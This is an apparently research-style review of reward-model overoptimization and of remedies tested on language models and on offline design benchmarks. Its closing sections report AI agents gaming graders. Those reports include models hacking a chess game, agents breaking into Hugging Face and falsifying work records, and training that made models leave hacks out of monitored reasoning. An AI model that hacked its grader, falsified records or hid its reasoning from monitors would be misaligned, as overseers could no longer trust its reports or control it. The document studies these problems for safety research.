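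Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the corresponding experiment on language models. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the true reward. Besides the mean and the minimum, they tried the mean minus a multiple of the variance of the five scores. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the preference labels, because human raters disagree about that often.

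The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500. With clean labels, all three ways of combining the five reward models (mean, minimum and variance penalty) avoided overoptimization and ended with gold scores about 30% higher than a single reward model. With noisy labels, the minimum and the variance penalty still avoided overoptimization, and the improvement reached about 75%, but the mean overoptimized. One reward model that badly overrates a response can raise the mean, but the minimum rises only if the other four overrate the response too.

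Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. During training with noisy labels, a policy that maximized the mean moved towards responses on which the reward models disagreed, and the variance among them grew to about two and a half times its starting value. With the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%.

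The two sets of results agree fairly well. Averaging helps in both settings, and the minimum adds little when labels are clean. The minimum matters most when labels are noisy, but Design-Bench doesn't vary label noise. An experimenter could test the effect of noise by adding it to the training scores of an Ehrlich function and comparing the mean and the minimum at each noise level. This would take far less computing than the language experiment, where generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

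Ensembles of either kind do not remove errors that all their members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found such errors in reward models.

### Capping the change in probability

A KL penalty is the usual way to keep a policy near a trusted starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping. The penalty's weight also isn't directly tied to the harm a user wants to avoid. In *Conformal Policy Control*, the user instead sets a tolerable rate of violations, such as 10% infeasible sequences, and the method calculates how far the policy may move.

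It needs a safe policy $\pi_0$ that already meets the tolerance and an optimized policy $\pi$ that may not. The combined policy caps the ratio between them and rescales the result:

$$\pi_\beta(a) \propto \min\left(\pi(a),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a)\right)$$

For an invented example, let the safe policy produce 90% ordinary outputs, 8% good ones and 2% infeasible ones, while the optimized policy produces 5%, 15% and 80%. If the ratio is the same for every output within a group, the cap has this effect:

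| Cap $\beta$ | Ordinary | Good | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| 5 | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| 40 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

The combined policy matches the safe policy when the cap is low and the optimized policy when it is high. With a cap in between, it can produce more good outputs than either, because the cap cuts the infeasible outputs, which gained the most probability during optimization.

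The method chooses the cap using outputs of the safe policy, where the user knows which ones were violations. To estimate the combined policy's violation rate without running it, the method weights each output by how much more likely the combined policy is to produce it than the safe policy is. It starts from a very low cap, raises it step by step and stops before the first cap with an unacceptable estimate. Picking the highest cap with an acceptable estimate instead would favour estimates that are too low by luck. The method also adds an imaginary output to the estimate, treats it as the worst possible violation and gives it the largest weight that a new output could have.

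The resulting guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \leq \alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerance, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration example replaces another. With a tolerance of 10%, a maximum loss of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the expected violation rate is at most 14.5%.

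The guarantee holds for any reward and any optimized policy, however it was produced, provided that the safe policy meets the tolerance, both policies can produce the same outputs with computable probabilities, and the mix of prompts doesn't change. It covers only the average risk over prompts and calibration samples, so the risk on a particular prompt may be much higher. Computing the exact weights is impractical, so the experiments use approximations, which the theorem doesn't cover.

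One experiment used an Ehrlich function with sequences of length 32, 32 possible letters and four motifs of four letters. A 14-million-parameter language model learned from a genetic algorithm's results and then trained on true scores over several rounds. Without the cap, more than 80% of its outputs soon became infeasible. With it, the infeasible share followed the chosen tolerance. The best results came from tolerances above 60%, which slightly outperformed the uncapped policy, probably because fewer evaluations were wasted. The cap therefore improved efficiency, but few people would call a policy with such a high tolerance safe.

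The experiment is also not strictly about overoptimization, because the model received true scores between rounds and the cap controlled infeasibility, which the oracle returns directly, rather than the gap between proxy and true scores. In an offline design problem, researchers would have to define a violation using the true score, for instance as a design that scores worse than the best one in the data.

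*Conformal Policy Control* also includes a test of a related procedure on medical question answering, but without an optimized policy. The procedure chose a confidence threshold for deleting claims from answers that GPT-3.5 had already written, to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. It met its target and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This result is useful for filtering, but it doesn't test whether the cap transfers to policies trained on reward models.

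There is a theoretical reason to try one. A KL penalty is an average, so it can fail to stop a policy from greatly multiplying the probability of a very rare, overrated output. The cap limits how much the policy can multiply the probability of any output. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the clipped probabilities add up to 0.15, so no output can become more than 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as likely as under the safe policy. Calibration would still require people to label violations among the safe policy's responses, and it would take many labels if violations are rare.

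### Setting the strength with a few true labels

Most remedies have a strength that someone must choose, such as $\tau$ or the weight of a KL penalty. Strictly offline work has no true scores to guide the choice, which is why Beckham looked for validation metrics that could replace them. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, instead use 200 examples with known answers. Their policy selects an output $y$ with probability proportional to

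$$p(y)^{a}\,e^{b\,r(y)}$$

where $p$ is the starting model and $r$ is the proxy score. With $a = 1$, this is the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $1/b$. Setting $b = 0$ ignores the proxy, and raising $a$ concentrates the policy on outputs that the starting model already considers likely. The algorithm scores outputs for the 200 examples with both the proxy and the truth, then adjusts $a$ and $b$ by gradient ascent to raise the average true score.

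A controlled test paired a model that answers multiple-choice science questions about images with an artificial proxy that rewarded a wrong answer at a chosen rate. The model alone was right 63.4% of the time, or 66.1% if it always gave its most likely answer. With an accurate proxy, the calibrated policy mostly followed the proxy. As the proxy got worse, $b$ shrank and accuracy fell gradually to about the level of the model alone, while a policy that always followed the proxy got much worse. When the proxy was right less than 40% of the time, roughly chance level for these questions, calibration made $b$ negative, so the policy treated the proxy's choice as evidence against that answer.

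They also tried school mathematics problems, using the likelihoods that four language models assigned to each solution as the proxies. With Gemma-3-1B writing the solutions, the candidate with the highest calibrated score was correct 62.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the best uncalibrated version of best-of-n and 43.7% for a single sample. With the strongest of the four, Phi-3.5-mini, calibration did no better than best-of-n (84.3% compared with 84.5%).

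Neither experiment used a reward model fitted to human preferences. The artificial proxy made mistakes at a fixed rate, so stronger optimization could not lead the policy to a region where they were more common. Human raters would also need to provide many more labels. In the mathematics experiment, one answer key per problem was enough to mark up to 200 solutions to each of 200 problems, or up to 40,000 in total, whereas a rater would have to judge each open-ended response separately. With only one judgement for each of 200 prompts, the margin of error for an accuracy near 50% would be about seven percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to fine-tune a penalty.

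No one appears to have tried this method on a design problem, although it would suit a laboratory that can make a few measurements before the final check. If a search saves designs at five steps, 40 measurements at each step might show where the true score peaks. Unlike a laboratory or human raters, an exact oracle could provide a curve of how much true score is lost with 10, 50 or 200 labels compared with the best possible setting.

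### Dropping criteria at random

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers often write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and reward the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marks as satisfied. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of overoptimization in this kind of training. They used the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

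One proposed remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. The same reduced rubric applies to all responses to a prompt, so the comparison stays fair. A response that beats the others only by opening with a tidy summary gains no advantage when the criterion for good organization is left out.

Randomly dropping criteria makes an advantage noisier when it rests on one criterion than when it is spread across many. Suppose one response beats the average by 1 point on a single criterion, while another beats it by 0.1 points on each of ten criteria. If each criterion drops out independently with probability 0.5, both leads have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the single criterion and only 0.16 for the ten. The extra noise should slow learning from the single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

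Dropping half the rubric's criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Most of the smaller policies improved too, but dropping half gave the 1.7-billion-parameter policy no gain on medical questions. Dropping 60% of the criteria on medical questions made the 8-billion-parameter policy slightly worse than it was with the full rubric, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

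Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If two criteria measure the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes both only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half the time, and Yang and colleagues found that this raised gold scores further on both subjects and at every model size.

Dropout slowed the decline without preventing it. On science questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points with ordinary training. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5%, about ten points more than the late average with dropout. But finding the peak requires regular checks with a trusted judge, so dropout is most useful to developers who can't run such checks and don't know when to stop.

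The remedy has no obvious counterpart in offline design, because an assay usually returns one number and there are no separate criteria to drop. An Ehrlich function with many motifs could supply such criteria. An experimenter could fit a separate surrogate to the credit for each motif, combine the surrogates' predictions into the proxy, and leave out a few of them at random at each step of the search.

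### The evidence side by side

Of the remedies here, only pessimistic proxies and ensembles have relevant results in both settings. "Untested" in the table means that no published test seems to exist.

| Remedy | Offline design problems | Learned reward models and AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic proxy | Large gains on robots, a lower score on Superconductor | Prevented collapse without a KL penalty, but barely beat an ordinary reward model with one |
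| Cautious first stage, then more optimization | Untested | More hacking in one experiment with a doubtful measure |
| Mean of several proxies | Moderate gains on some tasks | Worked for best-of-n with clean labels, failed with noisy ones |
| Minimum of several proxies | About the same as the mean | Worked for best-of-n even with noisy labels, needed a small KL penalty in reinforcement learning |
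| Capped likelihood ratio | Untested offline; controlled infeasible outputs when the model received true scores | Untested |
| A few true labels | Untested | Untested on preference-trained reward models; worked with an artificial proxy |
| Random dropout of criteria | Untested | Slowed the decline in most runs |

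## Errors of learned reward models that design surrogates lack

Pessimistic proxies and ensembles address the errors a proxy makes where it has little training data. Learned reward models also err because labelers make mistakes, the underlying language model has biases, and a single reward model has to score answers to every kind of prompt. Standard design testbeds have none of these sources of error, though experimenters could add some.

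### Labels that misstate what people want

The experiments of Gao and colleagues do not include the gap between labels and what people want, which optimization can also exploit. More comparisons or a larger reward model may bring the proxy closer to the labels, but a reward model that predicted the labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and they trained it against two different reward models. In the second, a model wrote programs, and they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, although it counted as correct only if it passed all of about 34. Then 35 freelancers and 10 students judged outputs from before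 and after training without knowing which were which.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

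Correctness barely changed, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. With the first reward model, the judges' accuracy fell below chance. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds compared with 540), so they hadn't become careless. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests a judge wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. Training on the true reward instead raised correctness, and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

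The judges of the question task had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so the result applies to hurried judges. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection to the training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never saw the passage. The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other aids.

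They then reran the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy score rose with it. They conclude that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking in the simulated results. Their control run doesn't support this. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance without declining, so something else they changed must have stopped the decline. A rising proxy score with flat accuracy would also fit the original description of the problem. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, where the code cut about a third of the prompts.

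So this experiment is poor evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models. Still, both sets of results suggest that whether training improves the answer or the argument for it depends on whether the judge can check the answer. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimizing for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in released systems. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a likely example. OpenAI reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

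To include a judge who can't check everything, a design testbed would need one function for the true objective and another for the labels. For example, the true objective could be an Ehrlich function with four motifs of four letters, and the labels could depend on only two of the motifs. If a sequence starts with the two checked motifs half complete and the other two three-quarters complete, its label score is 0.25 and its true score is 0.14. If optimization completes the checked motifs without changing the others, the label score rises to 1 and the true score to 0.56. But if the new letters overwrite parts of the unchecked motifs and leave each of them a quarter complete, the label score is still 1 and the true score falls to 0.06. An experimenter could vary how much the judge sees by changing the number of checked motifs.

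The two-test reward for programs is a precedent for this. Wen and colleagues designed it after a pilot study in which judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. The full set of tests correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49. A crude rule can therefore imitate hurried judges quite well, but someone has to study the judges to find the right rule.

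### Judges who change

Optimization might make judges less accurate by finding outputs on which people were always easy to fool, or by changing how people judge. The experiment on questions and programs is evidence only of the first, because each judge saw a question only once and didn't know which model had produced the answer. A fixed labelling function can reproduce this effect, since its error rate rises when the policy moves towards outputs that it scores wrongly.

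People who use a chatbot for months may also change their standards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) raises the possibility that tuned models reinforce users' misconceptions, much like an echo chamber. If so, a user who has received many agreeable answers may later rate a correction more harshly.

An experimenter could write a labelling function that drifts, for instance by adding a bonus for any motif that appeared often in the previous round. This would take minutes to code, but the size and direction of the drift would be guesses. Results about which remedy works best would depend on those guesses, so researchers could learn little about people from them until someone measured how people's judgements change.

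### Errors inherited from a shared base model

Developers usually build a reward model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model. Two reward models built from the same pretrained model start with the same internal representation of language, so they may extrapolate incorrectly in the same way.

Eisenstein and colleagues separated this effect from ordinary randomness. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, which also determined the sample of text each copy saw. Fine-tuning each copy five times gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when one model picked the best of n outputs, the models that shared its pretraining rated the pick more highly than the other models did. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners from 16 candidates more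 than half the time.

An ensemble with five different pretraining seeds therefore worked better than one with five fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-n summarization, its choices beat ordinary summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a typical single model. But the members of the pretraining ensemble still shared some errors. Training an assistant against it raised the share of answers containing a list to about 50%, though only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data had one. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

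A simple model shows why agreement is weak evidence here. Suppose that each reward model's error on an output is $b + e_i$, where all the models share $b$ and each has its own independent $e_i$. The average of $k$ models then has an error with variance

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

If the shared and individual parts of each model's error both have variance 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. With normal errors, the shared part accounts on average for half of a single model's error but 83% of the five-model average's error. Disagreement between the models depends only on the individual parts, so it does not reveal the shared error, which makes up most of what remains. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* similarly proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on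 it converges to the best policy for the biased reward.

Changing the random seed adds only mild variety, because all five copies had the same architecture and were trained on the same kind of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. They ranked every possible one-word answer by reward for a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, and for many variants of that prompt. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends".

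The same difference appeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. It narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. About 100,000 comparisons largely removed it between Llama and Gemma, but not between either of them and a third base, Qwen. Neither leaning is exactly an error, since the question has no right answer, but the result shows that even tens of thousands of comparisons don't fully determine the reward.

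Surrogates for proteins could have the same problem if researchers built them on one protein language model, trained on large collections of natural sequences. Finding the shared errors on real proteins would require new measurements. An Ehrlich function would provide exact true scores, but no natural sequences contain its motifs, so an experimenter would have to invent the pretraining data too. Pretraining on sequences generated by the transition matrix would teach the base model little beyond which sequences are feasible. Pretraining on sequences that score well on other Ehrlich functions with some of the same motifs would teach it patterns that are useful for one objective and misleading for another. The experimenter could then use five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds to measure the shared and individual parts of the error directly.

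This would take more compute than a standard testbed, but not much by the standards of language models. A 14-million-parameter model was large enough for the Ehrlich experiment on capping the change in probability. Deciding how closely the invented pretraining data should match the objective is harder, because that choice largely determines how much error the surrogates share.

### Errors that follow meaning

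*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this and kept apologizing, and training collapsed. The paper gives this as a single illustration and doesn't explain how the reward model learned the pattern. Apologies in the training data may have appeared mostly in polite refusals of harmful requests, which raters had rightly preferred.

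A language model learns from its pretraining text that "I'm sorry" and "please forgive me" mean much the same thing, though they share no words. A reward model built on it can therefore overrate apologies of every form after seeing only a few. The work on value biases contains clear evidence of preferences that follow meaning. In a comparison of Llama and Gemma themselves, the words that Gemma favoured most strongly over Llama included "love" in several spellings and capitalizations and in Chinese characters. When the experimenters asked the reward models for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, and Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement. A preference for particular strings of letters would not have reversed with the question.

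Errors of this kind are harder for some methods to detect. In the worked Ehrlich example, the surrogate's worst mistakes involved pairs of letters that never occurred in the training data, so a simple count would have exposed them. Apologies, by contrast, are common in ordinary text, so no single phrase in an overly apologetic answer would look unusual. But people can detect this error by reading the answers. An engineer who finds an apology in each of twenty responses knows what has gone wrong, whereas nobody can tell that a protein is overrated by reading its amino acids.

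The policy's internal state may also help identify responses that exploit the reward model. Huang and colleagues sorted responses by hand into exploiting and normal ones, then compared the policy's internal representations of them. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploiting responses, 0.75 between two normal ones and 0.45 between an exploiting response and a normal one.

A testbed could imitate the way such an error spreads. An experimenter could define groups of interchangeable motifs, which all earn the same credit, and pretrain a base model on sequences where the motifs in a group occur in similar surroundings. If the surrogate's training data then made one motif look better than it is, the experimenter could check whether the surrogate also overrates the others in its group. But this would not reveal which meanings reward models tend to overrate, because that depends on what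 people write and approve of, and strings of abstract letters contain no information about either.

### Comparisons instead of measurements

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which reveal less than measured scores about how much better one answer is than another. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a tiny difference in gold score and a huge one produced the same label. For a pair that raters always judge the same way, the standard training loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other. The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1, 0.05 for a gap of 3 and 0.007 for a gap of 5. Training can always reduce it by widening the gap, so the size of the scores depends partly on when training stops. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies' scores after the experiments to correct for this.

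Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't set a zero point for a reward model's scores, so they also don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this can stop an ensemble from combining its models. Suppose one reward model scores all the answers to a prompt at around 5 and another scores them at around 0. The minimum is always the second model's score, so the first model has no effect. They fixed this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the scores for the two answers in each comparison towards zero. Surrogates trained on measured scores don't need this penalty, so anyone who moves a minimum ensemble from proteins to language should add it.

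Raters also disagree with one another. If 60% of them always prefer the concise answer and 40% always prefer the detailed one, the reward model learns to score the concise answer higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41 points. It would learn the same difference if every rater slightly preferred the concise answer. With enough optimization, everyone gets concise answers, including the 40% who always prefer detailed ones.

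All of this is easy to add to a testbed. For each pair of designs, the experimenter draws a label that prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\left(\frac{f(x) - f(y)}{T}\right)$$

where $f$ is the true score and $T$ sets how noisy the judge is. With $T = 0.25$, a sequence that scores 1 beats one that scores 1/2 in 88% of comparisons. Comparisons even solve one of the problems with Ehrlich functions, because an infeasible sequence can simply lose to every feasible one, and nobody has to replace its score of minus infinity with an arbitrary number.

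Replacing scores with comparisons reduces the information in the data. In the worked example with sequences of eight letters, 37% of random pairs of feasible sequences have equal scores, so their labels are random. The score of one random feasible sequence carries about 1.6 bits of information, while a comparison of two carries at most one bit. A surrogate trained on comparisons may therefore do worse only because it had less information, so a fair test would also include a run with more comparisons. To imitate disagreement between raters, the experimenter could draw labels from two different Ehrlich functions, one for each group of raters. The true objective would then depend on how much weight each group deserves, which is an ethical question as well as a statistical one.

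### One reward model for many prompts

An ordinary design problem has one objective and one search. A chatbot's reward model scores answers to millions of prompts, and researchers usually report the average. If training improves the answers to 95% of prompts by 0.1 points and makes the rest worse by 1 point, the average still rises by 0.045. Averaging KL divergence across prompts can also hide such differences. An average of 2 could mean that the policy hasn't changed on 99 prompts out of 100 and has a divergence of 200 on the other one.

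In the dispute over misleading models, Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training and got a policy that answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter. Such a policy is right on nearly every question where that letter is correct and wrong on nearly all the others, and its average accuracy is close to 50%, about the same as guessing on every question would give. Even the starting model released with the original paper answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which its authors hadn't known.

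An experimenter could add prompts to a testbed by generating many Ehrlich functions with the same transition matrix but different motifs, and using each function's list of motifs as a prompt. The surrogate would take a list and a sequence and predict how well the sequence fits the list. Training it on some lists and optimizing against it on new ones would test whether overoptimization is worse on unfamiliar prompts. The results should include the average true score and the share of prompts on which the true score ended below its starting value.

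Scoring would take little computing. A best-of-60,000 experiment on 1,000 prompts needs 60 million true scores, which is 0.03% of the number that Stanton and colleagues used to tune one search algorithm. The main drawback is that the surrogate's task is harder, because it has to learn what the prompt specifies. A bad design may therefore result from the surrogate misreading the prompt's list rather than from the search exploiting a poor extrapolation. Checking the surrogate on random sequences before the search would help to distinguish these causes.

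### Fresh labels during training

Experiments with several rounds of training showed that fresh labels, which the rules of offline design forbid, can greatly reduce overoptimization when the labels are right. Fresh labels help less when the raters are mistaken.

With the reward model built for the question task, judges approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. If every wrong answer had the same chance of approval and five judges voted independently, a majority would approve 33% of wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. Voting would therefore make the labels more accurate before training but less accurate afterwards. Collecting more labels after training would teach the next reward model to favour the misleading arguments. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that when a policy and an evaluator adapt to each other, they often stabilize the evaluator's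 blind spots instead of removing them.

Some methods update the reward model during training without collecting new labels. Huang and colleagues propose one in which the reward model also receives the policy's internal state. After each training step, the method trains the reward model to prefer the highest-reward response in a group of eight over the lowest-reward one. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, this raised the length-corrected win rate on a standard chat benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on a test set of preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the internal state with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the internal state seems to provide useful information.

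But the new labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the model already overrates apologies, the most apologetic response will often be labeled as preferred, and the update may strengthen the error. A testbed could show when such updates correct an error and when they reinforce it, because the experimenter could compare every generated label with the true score.

Adding fresh labels to a testbed only requires allowing oracle queries during the search. Each query takes very little compute, so the experimenter has to set a limit, such as 2,000 new labels over four rounds. Without a limit, the optimizer could search the true objective directly, leaving no proxy to study. Fresh labels also mean the problem is no longer offline, so results from existing offline benchmarks are no longer a fair comparison.

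### What experimenters can add, and what it costs

| Feature of learned reward models | Can a design testbed include it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons instead of scores | Yes | Less information per label |
| Fresh labels | Yes | A limit on queries; the problem is no longer offline |
| Many prompts | Yes | A surrogate that has to interpret a task description |
| Shared base model | Yes, with invented pretraining data | Several pretraining runs and an arbitrary choice of data |
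| Fixed mistakes in the labels | Partly | A study of real judges to find out which mistakes to copy |
| Judges who change | Only with a guessed rule | Long-term studies of people, to replace the guess |
| Errors that follow meaning | Only the way they spread | None would be enough, because the content comes from human language |

Comparisons and fresh labels should come first, because they need only a few lines of code and have a known form. Changes lower in the table depend more on the experimenter's choices. Writing a biased labelling function also gives up one advantage of design testbeds, which is that their errors arise naturally, and a remedy that works on planted errors may fail on natural ones.

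Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on models that had become misleading through ordinary training. The probe did little better than chance at detecting their wrong outputs. In earlier work, a similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

Adding every feature at once would also make the results hard to interpret. The first five features in the table can each be present or absent, which gives 32 versions of a testbed. With ten random seeds per version, a full comparison of one remedy would take 320 runs, which is feasible for small sequence models but not for experiments with human raters. Testing the standard testbed alone and then with each feature added separately would take 60 runs and show which features are enough on their own to make the remedy fail.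 It would miss combinations, such as fresh labels from mistaken judges, so those need separate runs.

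## Optimizers that understand how they are scored

A testbed's optimizer is usually gradient ascent or a genetic algorithm, and experimenters can add comparisons, mistaken judges and new labels without changing it. Such an optimizer only proposes designs and receives scores, whereas a capable language-model agent can also work out how its grader produces the score and act on what it learns. This makes adversarial Goodhart possible, in which a second agent with its own goals exploits the measure.

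### Fixed functions and graders within reach

A design search looks for $\max_x \hat f(x)$, and the design $x$ is all it can choose. Every overestimate that it could exploit exists before it starts, because nothing it does changes the surrogate. An agent's problem is closer to

$$\max_{x,\,a}\ \hat f_a(o_a(x))$$

Here $a$ is everything the agent does besides submitting $x$, $o_a(x)$ is the evidence the grader then receives, and $\hat f_a$ is the grader after the agent's actions. An agent can raise its score by hiding or falsifying evidence, which changes $o_a(x)$, or by tampering with the grader, which changes $\hat f_a$. Even an agent that does neither can use its knowledge of the grader to pick a worse $x$ that scores better. The cobra breeders did this by supplying what they knew the authorities would pay for.

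Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. In evaluator-level exploitation, a policy models the judge and targets its blind spots. In environment-level exploitation, the policy changes the tests, logs or tools that produce the score.

Knowledge of the grader can also replace search. On the hardest Ehrlich functions, a genetic algorithm had to make four specific changes at once, which random mutation almost never does. An agent that has read the scoring rule can make all four in one step, and it can find an exploit in the same way. A KL penalty may keep training from reaching an overrated output that starts with a tiny probability, but reasoning can make an exploit likely before any training on the task.

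Palisade Research told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine that the models can't beat, and left the stored position where the models could access it. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Both models are old now, and the first figure counts hacks while the second counts attempts, so the gap is only a rough sign that more capable models hack more.

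### Agents that tried to learn how OpenAI graded them

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

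The agents believed the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained in an unintended way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so a simpler cheat that the agents already had would have earned a passing score. Because of their belief, the agents looked for ways to falsify their records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

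In a design search, the surrogate determines where gradient ascent goes from a given starting point. Here, a researcher could not have predicted the agents' behaviour even with perfect copies of the scorer and the true objective, because the agents were responding to a check that they wrongly believed existed. OpenAI describes a similar mistake in safety tests, where a model may correctly recognize that its alignment is being evaluated but wrongly conclude that the evaluation rewards obeying every instruction.

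METR's data left out a small part of the activity, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR's account also covers a single incident, so it isn't evidence of how common such behaviour is. Newer models may behave better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

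In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the role of beliefs directly. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about what the grader rewards, so that the models believed it rewarded behaviour that conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They then measured how often each model did what it believed the grader rewarded, using successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. Apollo Research, which carried out the work with OpenAI, concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training goes on. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar result from a much simpler experiment, in which a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as its training progressed.

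### Shortcuts missing from the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating. To estimate what happens when training also acts on this reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training did not act on the reasoning, hacking-related words stayed about as frequent.

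The 61% figure overstates how much open hacking declined. Of every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned 89 and left 11 unmentioned. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the associated features, there would be 126 by the end, with 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Mentioned hacks would then have fallen by only 10%, while unmentioned ones quadrupled. A monitor that counted telltale words would have shown a large improvement.

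The model need not have intended to hide anything. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and if the score also depends on the written reasoning, a hack that the model doesn't mention there can score better than one it discusses. OpenAI found in earlier work that optimizing the written reasoning didn't eliminate misbehaviour and could make a model hide its intent.

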